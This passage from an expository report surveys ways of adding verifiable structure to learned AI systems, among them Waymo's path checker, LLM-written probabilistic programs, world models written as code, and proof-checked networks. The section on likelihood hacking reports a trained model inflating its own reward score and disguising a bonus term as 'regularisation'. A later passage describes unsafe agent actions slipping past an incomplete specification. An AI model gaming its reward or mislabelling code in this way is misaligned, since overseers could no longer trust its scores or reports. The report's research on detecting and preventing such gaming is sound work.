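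Several of the best entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are structured systems that pair a language model with an explicit model of the game, which the language model writes as code. Tycho's reported score on the public games is 100 percent, and baseline1's is 99 percent at a cost of $400. No entry on the list relies, as AXIOM does, on a hand-designed, object-based Bayesian model without a language model.

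### Objects and road maps inside a learned driver

Waymo uses built-in structure in a large commercial self-driving system. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes training its driving software end to end, so an error in the final driving can adjust every part of the network. The parts communicate through embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, but the network also outputs explicit objects, their attributes, and elements of a road map.

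One part of the network combines the camera, lidar and radar data so the car can react quickly. Another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, it can signal that the car should take another route. A third part predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate onboard layer checks that path before the car follows it.

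Explicit objects make such a check possible. If the proposed path passes 60 centimeters from a cyclist and the rule requires a meter, a short program can reject the path by comparing two positions, without anyone having to understand the embeddings. Waymo also uses these objects to run large numbers of simulations and to score the driving during training.

The company doesn't say which rules the layer enforces, how often it rejects a path, or whether anyone has proved anything about it. Some of its signals come from the same learned model that proposes the path, so if that model misses the cyclist, the check may too. The embeddings also carry information that the explicit objects leave out, so an engineer can't fully explain a maneuver from the objects alone, just as the named concepts in a leaky bottleneck model don't fully explain its answers.

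The evidence that Waymo's cars are safe is statistical. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that they had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. They had 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities in each of three categories: crashes with airbag deployment, injuries, and serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much the structure contributed, because there is no version of the system without explicit objects for comparison.

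Waymo benefits from scale as well. In the Waymo presentation *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke says that performance improves with model size and data once the architecture is good. But Waymo rejects relying on scale alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate and a car can't undo a mistake (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Thirumalai has a commercial interest in saying so. Jones (2025) notes in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the company published its design after fatal incidents involving pets drew criticism.

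### Will anyone use the safer system?

In late 2026, the most capable general-purpose AI systems are all scaled learned systems, so the strong version of the capability premise, that structured systems would replace them, is false for now. The scaling experiments provide no evidence that this will change soon, because even the networks with the most built-in symmetry get most of their information from data.

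This matters for safety because a system prevents accidents only where people use it. Suppose an industry's learned controllers cause 1,000 accidents a year. A structured replacement would prevent 90 percent of them if every operator used it, but it is so much less capable that only 5 percent adopt it, and it prevents 45 accidents. A checking layer that stops only 30 percent of accidents, but reduces performance so little that every operator adopts it, prevents 300.

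A regulator could require the structured replacement whether or not customers would choose it. But the regulator would have to justify the lost capability, which may itself matter for safety. For example, a driving system that is easier to verify but less capable could brake too late in unusual traffic and hit someone.

The evidence better supports a modest version of the premise, that developers can build in some structure without giving up scale. Nearly every leading model of molecules has some exact symmetries built in, because they improve the model and have few drawbacks. Waymo's learned driving system, which operates on public roads, still represents objects explicitly. But a symmetry guarantees only a narrow property, and a check of the car's planned path is reliable only if the system has identified the objects around it correctly.

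## Large learned models that write structured programs

The Bitter Lesson concerns how AI systems acquire their abilities and leaves open what form their output takes. A language model that nobody can read can still write a short probabilistic program that people can read, which puts the structure in the output rather than in the model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for agents built on language models, describes one such arrangement, in which the language model writes code that serves as the world model. Because the code computes the effects of an action the same way every time, people can prove things about it.

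### What a proof about the program covers

If a language model, rather than a person, writes the two-sensor alarm program, the same proof shows that a false alarm has probability 0.0004, because the proof uses only the program's numbers and the dependencies between its variables. Once engineers have checked and installed the program, it runs without the language model.

The proof covers only one program, so each new program the language model writes needs its own proof. A model that has written a hundred correct alarms may get the next one wrong. The proof also doesn't cover what the model does while it works. An agent with access to a company's network could write a provably correct alarm and delete a database in the same session.

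The proof also does not show that the model chose the right requirement. Suppose the model writes both the program and the requirement, and the requirement is only that the probability of a false alarm be at most 0.001. An alarm that never sounds meets this requirement. To exclude it, someone has to add a second requirement, such as that the alarm miss at most 10 percent of faults. The original program misses 9.75 percent, so it barely meets the second requirement.

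Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, accepts this limit and doesn't try to prove that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound, because either proof would require a formal account of the world.

### Steering a language model as it writes

Programmers can also apply constraints while a language model is writing. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an inference problem, in which the language model supplies the prior and the user's constraints take the place of observations.

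Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed the method for writing code. They want to sample a text x with probability

g(x) = p(x) × Φ(x) / Z,

where p(x) is the language model's own probability for the text, Φ(x) is the combined score from a set of checks, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A check that simply accepts or rejects a text gives it a score of 1 or 0.

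The usual way to enforce a grammar is to block every next token that would break it. This guarantees grammatical output but can distort how often the model produces each grammatical text. For example, suppose the model begins with "A" 90 percent of the time and with "B" 10 percent of the time. Only 1 percent of what it would write after "A" is grammatical, while everything it would write after "B" is. Among grammatical texts, about 8 percent begin with "A" (0.009 out of 0.109). But blocking tokens one at a time still produces "A" 90 percent of the time, because the method allows "A" and blocks only the ungrammatical continuations that follow.

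Sequential Monte Carlo corrects this with its weights. Each particle is an unfinished text, which the program extends with tokens that the grammar allows. In the example, a text that begins with "A" keeps only 1 percent of its weight at the next step, because the constraint rules out 99 percent of what the model would have written. The weights also reflect slower checks, such as running the unfinished code.

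Loula and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with ten texts at a time. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for Python and 8-billion-parameter models for the other tasks.

| Task | Extra check | Model alone | Grammar only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal of a block-stacking plan | Simulate the plan | 6% | 9% | 42% |
| Write Python for data analysis | Run the code and look for errors | 21% | Not used | 41% |
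| Turn a question into a database query | Match columns to tables | 53% | 56% | 62% |
| Propose a drug-like molecule | Check that the molecule is valid | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1. In three of the four tasks, a small model with the full method outperformed a model more than eight times as large. Filtering only finished texts could enforce the same rules, but it wastes more computation. In three tasks, the full method did at least as well as weighting finished texts, with a tenth as many samples.

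In the database task, every finished query follows the grammar, but 38 percent return the wrong result, so a formal constraint may guarantee little. The language model still determines most of the content, and nobody has verified how it does so.

### Statistical models from small language models

In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) had language models with up to 8 billion parameters write whole probabilistic programs in PyMC, a Python library, for given datasets.

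RefineStat checks each statement as the language model writes it. If the model uses the argument name "sd" where PyMC expects "sigma", RefineStat has the model rewrite that part. It also checks that each distribution exists, that the program defines variables before using them, and that parameters lie in the permitted range. These checks miss some errors. For example, a range check can't distinguish a variance from a standard deviation, because both are positive.

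The system then runs inference and applies seven diagnostics. Five check the sampler, including whether separate Markov chains agree and whether they provide enough effectively independent samples. The other two check whether the system can reliably estimate how well the program predicts unseen data. A program must pass at least five of the seven. If it fails, the language model rewrites the likelihood or the prior. Among the programs that pass, RefineStat keeps the one it estimates will predict unseen data best.

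Without these checks, 10 or 11 percent of programs ran and produced posterior samples. Enforcing Python's grammar raised this to 21 percent, and RefineStat raised it to 45 to 50 percent. The table compares predictions from programs written by RefineStat using a 7-billion-parameter model, by experts, and by OpenAI's o3. Scores are logarithmic, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Expert | RefineStat | o3 |
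|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.7 |
| Lengths and ages of dugongs | 22.4 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine falcon population | −112.6 | −114.3 | −133.3 |
| Heart surgery on infants | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | −35.0 |

RefineStat's programs did about as well as the experts' on two datasets, better on one, and clearly worse on two. These are standard datasets that may have been in the language models' training data, although the results held up when Kanda and colleagues changed how they presented the data to one model.

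The diagnostics prevented at least one serious mistake. For the simulated counts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without RefineStat wrote a program with an apparently excellent score of −21.6, but the score was meaningless because the program's Markov chains had settled in completely different places. Passing the diagnostics is much weaker evidence that a program describes the world correctly. The alarm program that omits the shared power supply could pass all seven, because its sampler works and its predictions have a finite score.

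### Programs that inflate their own scores

RefineStat calculates a program's predictive score from the likelihood that the program itself reports. Karwowski, Kaddar, Staton and colleagues (2026) found in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* that this becomes risky when developers train a language model to maximize such a score.

A proper statistical model divides a total probability of 1 among all possible datasets, so it can make one dataset more probable only by making others less so. Common probabilistic programming languages don't enforce this. Suppose a program predicts a camera's distance reading with a typical error of 2 centimeters. If the reading matches the prediction exactly, the reading's probability density is about 20 per meter. If the program counts the same reading twice, it multiplies 20 by 20 and reports 400, although the prediction is no better.

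Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking. In formal terms, a program hacks if, for some setting of its inputs,

∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1,

where Z(y) is the likelihood it reports for data y. For discrete data, the integral is a sum.

The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write PyMC programs that explain three tosses of a biased coin. The reward was the logarithm of the likelihood that each program reported. Three tosses have only eight possible outcomes, so the researchers could add up the likelihoods for all of them. If a program treats every bias as equally likely, the correct likelihoods are 1/4 each for three heads and three tails and 1/12 for each of the other six outcomes, which add up to 1. A program that reports correct likelihoods cannot earn a reward above zero, because no probability exceeds 1.

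By the fifth training step in each of two runs, one of the eight programs checked had a total other than 1. Some later programs reached the researchers' cap of 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of at least 485 million. One program added a bonus labeled "regularisation", a standard term for discouraging extreme estimates, so a reader who trusted the label would have taken the bonus for normal practice. It was worth 23 at a bias of 0.6 and 138 at exactly 0.5, regardless of the tosses.

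Such programs were still uncommon. Arbitrary bonus terms appeared in 4.6 percent of valid programs in one run and 3.6 percent in the other, and only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs earned a reward above zero. The runs lasted fewer than 30 steps, and the instructions listed the bonus function among the permitted tools. The experiment therefore shows that a small model finds the exploit quickly, but not how far the exploit would spread in longer training.

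Karwowski and colleagues propose restricting the language in which the model writes. A program must observe each data point exactly once and may not use it before then. It may not add arbitrary terms to its score or add two probability densities together. They prove that no program following these rules can hack its likelihood. Each data point contributes one factor from a proper distribution, which may depend on earlier data points. Each factor adds up to 1 over the possible values of its data point, so the product adds up to 1 over all possible datasets.

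With such programs, the average score on new data equals a constant minus the relative entropy between the true distribution and the program's distribution. A language model can then raise the expected score only by describing the data better. The rules support the premise of constraint more strongly than a ban on long words does, because they exclude a failure that would corrupt the whole search for a good model. A checker can enforce the rules only because the output is a program with a precise meaning.

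The practical tools are less complete than the theorem. The checker for PyMC rejected all 20 selected exploits and accepted an honest program, but Python lets a program change its own internals, so no such checker can catch everything. Stan's syntax is more restrictive, which allows stronger guarantees. Of 1,163 Stan models the researchers collected online, 62 percent fit the rules, either as written or after mechanical changes. The researchers expect two additions to raise this to about 80 percent. Many of the models that don't fit use techniques that are harmless when a trusted statistician uses them. Even under the rules, a program could gain an undeserved score through numerical overflow or faulty approximate inference.

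### World models written as code

Language models can also write programs that predict what will happen next. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, did this for two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Instead of one large program, a language model wrote hundreds of small ones, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

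p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

The system fits the weights θ to observed play. Suppose one program gives probability 0.9 to the player moving left and 0.1 to standing still, while another, which accounts for walls, gives 0.1 and 0.9. If their weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for standing still. After normalization, the combined model gives standing still a probability of 0.9. The system deletes programs whose weights are close to zero.

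The system learned enough about Montezuma's Revenge to reach the first key, even in a rearranged level, from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps. A standard reinforcement learning method hadn't reached the key after 20 million steps. In Pong, however, the system lost by about 12 points on average, while the standard method won by 17 after 20 million steps. The researchers also had to adapt an object detector by hand for each game.

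The model of Montezuma's Revenge ran to more than 4,000 lines. A person can read any one of its small programs, but a prediction may depend on many programs and their weights. An earlier system, WorldCoder, wrote fewer than 100 lines, but its model let the player fly. Even the longer model predicted the complete next state correctly in only 31 percent of randomly chosen test frames. Adding rules that exclude physically impossible scenes hardly changed this figure, but it raised the number of successful plans from two to five in nine attempts.

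A program of this kind is easy to test against the past. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, studied which parts of this approach help on ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov had built baseline1, one of the strong entries on ARC Prize's community leaderboard. The new study compared four simpler agents on the benchmark's 25 public games:

- The first described the game in text.
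- The second also had to write a program that models the game.
- The third also received regular instructions to simplify its program.
- The fourth also had to reproduce every recorded observation exactly, using checking tools that Rodionov supplied.

The fourth agent scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, sometimes only narrowly. It also used substantially more resources. Requiring a program didn't help by itself. With GPT-5.5, the text-only agent beat the second agent at both levels of effort. With the newer GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent completed every level with 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov ran each combination in the main study only once per game, so small differences may be due to chance.

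A capable agent therefore doesn't need an explicit world model to play well, at least on these games. The program's advantage is that other people can run it and look for errors. But replaying past moves tests the program only on what the agent has already seen. If the player has touched red blocks but never green ones, a program that lets the player walk through green blocks will pass the test even if green blocks are solid in the game.

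Physical contact, which a mug-grasping robot depends on, is harder to model in code. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), planning with a generated program succeeded in 72 percent of attempts to move a simulated arm to a target, compared with 100 percent for planning with the simulator's own physics. The gap was also large on an object-pushing task, where consulting the real simulator for some candidate plans closed most of it. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether leading models can write three-dimensional worlds as code, and reports substantial gaps between producing code that runs and producing a physically coherent world.

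### Neural networks written from a specification

A language model can write a neural network that people can verify. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model received a plain-language description of a task and wrote a Python program that set every weight of a small network without using training data. The researchers then tried to prove that each network was correct on every input in a stated domain.

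They succeeded for 12 of 15 networks. A 13th, which calculates income tax, is provably within $1.90 of the correct amount for incomes up to $2 million. The other two handle noisy signals, where no network can always be right.

One of the 12 checks card numbers with the Luhn formula. It converts each of 16 digits to a value from 0 to 9, adds the values, and accepts the number if the sum is a multiple of 10. There are 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but the sum can take only 145 values, from 0 to 144. The proof took a tenth of a second because the network's hidden units depend only on this sum. The networks that general-purpose verifiers check rarely have a design that simplifies the proof this much.

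The proofs also cover rounding. Standard 32-bit arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exactly. Most of the networks use small whole numbers or simple binary fractions as weights. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum total no more than 2²⁴, in suitable units, the hardware never rounds, whatever order it adds them in. This rules out the trick that Szász and colleagues used to fool verifiers. But the guarantee does not apply if the network runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

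The proofs showed that one network, which finds shortest paths, is correct only up to a distance of 4,096. The researchers therefore predicted that on a path with steps of length 5, the first error would occur at step 820, where the distance reaches 4,100, and they found it there. The network had passed every test on graphs with up to 200 points. In a separate experiment, the researchers made networks incorrect by changing single weights. Random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of 567 such changes, while the proof methods caught all of them.

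To test whether the method works on new tasks, the researchers generated 30 specifications with random details, such as calendars with unusual week lengths. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each, and 25 were provably exact on the first attempt. The other five calculated taxes and were off by at most 11 cents when tested at every whole-dollar amount. When trained instead of written, networks with the same architecture as the Luhn checker still performed at chance after 10.2 million examples, although trained networks did learn to check Sudoku grids perfectly.

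These results cover small networks for tasks with exact rules, and none is a transformer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program would be simpler for a rule used on its own. They also warn that a wrong specification "is certified just as readily". A network can fail without warning outside its domain. For example, the calendar network returns a weekday even for a date that doesn't exist.

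### ARIA changes its plans

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed a major program because general-purpose models improved so quickly. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program has £59 million and aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. Dalrymple, the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, was the program's first director.

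The original plan included £18 million for machine-learning research on specialized AI that could use the program's verification tools. ARIA canceled that part shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund now seemed likely to "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the money to the verification tools. It later dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority.

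In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann argues that because AI agents can write software much faster than people can verify it, the agents should also produce proofs that a small trusted checker can check. An earlier American program had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with a crew. Proofs for large systems took too much human work, but Ammann expects AI to change that. The Safeguarded AI program had also hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards, but she now considers timely international agreement less likely.

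The thesis is a plan, and the program runs until the end of 2027. The thesis assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without being trusted blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that their usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She writes that as the agents prove more, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

### Why specifications are still expensive

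A computer-checked proof may now require little human labor. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reported that November, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a human-led project in 2024 and planned to spend five years just reducing the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s.

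The proof is enormous, but its specification fits in one line. For every whole number n greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

A mathematician can compare this with the formal version in minutes. She also needs a list of the axioms the proof uses, because an agent could add the theorem as an axiom instead of proving it. The proof checker verifies the rest, so she doesn't have to understand or trust the agents.

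Agents can write proofs quickly partly because the checker rejects every mistake, so they can try thousands of steps without a person reviewing them. Specifications have no such checker. A computer can detect that two requirements contradict each other, or that a program violates one of them, but it can't detect that a consistent requirement leaves out something people care about.

Suppose engineers want a kitchen robot never to hand anyone a dangerously hot object. They might forbid it to pick up anything above 60 degrees, but then it can't take a pan off the stove. If they apply the limit only to the part the robot touches, the robot may lift a pan of boiling water by its cool handle and give it to a child. They could add a rule about who may receive the pan, but then they would have to define "child" and "give". A language model can suggest each of these cases in seconds, but people still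 have to decide which behavior they want and notice when a case is missing. In the experiments with temporal logic, people often overlooked such gaps even in a simple game.

Koomullil tested an AI agent that worked with files in a controlled environment, where the Lean proof checker allowed an action only if it met the conditions in a specification. The system blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted and no harmless ones. A simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28 percent of the unsafe actions. The 33 percent that got past the proof checker did so because the specification was incomplete and didn't cover them. The record of those actions showed which conditions to extend, but only after the failures had occurred.

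If the same language model writes both a program and its specification, one misunderstanding can affect both. For example, a robot's temperature sensor may report Fahrenheit while the model writes both the program and the specification for Celsius. A proof that the program meets the specification can then succeed, even though the robot will treat a reading of 60 as hot when the object is at about 16 degrees Celsius.
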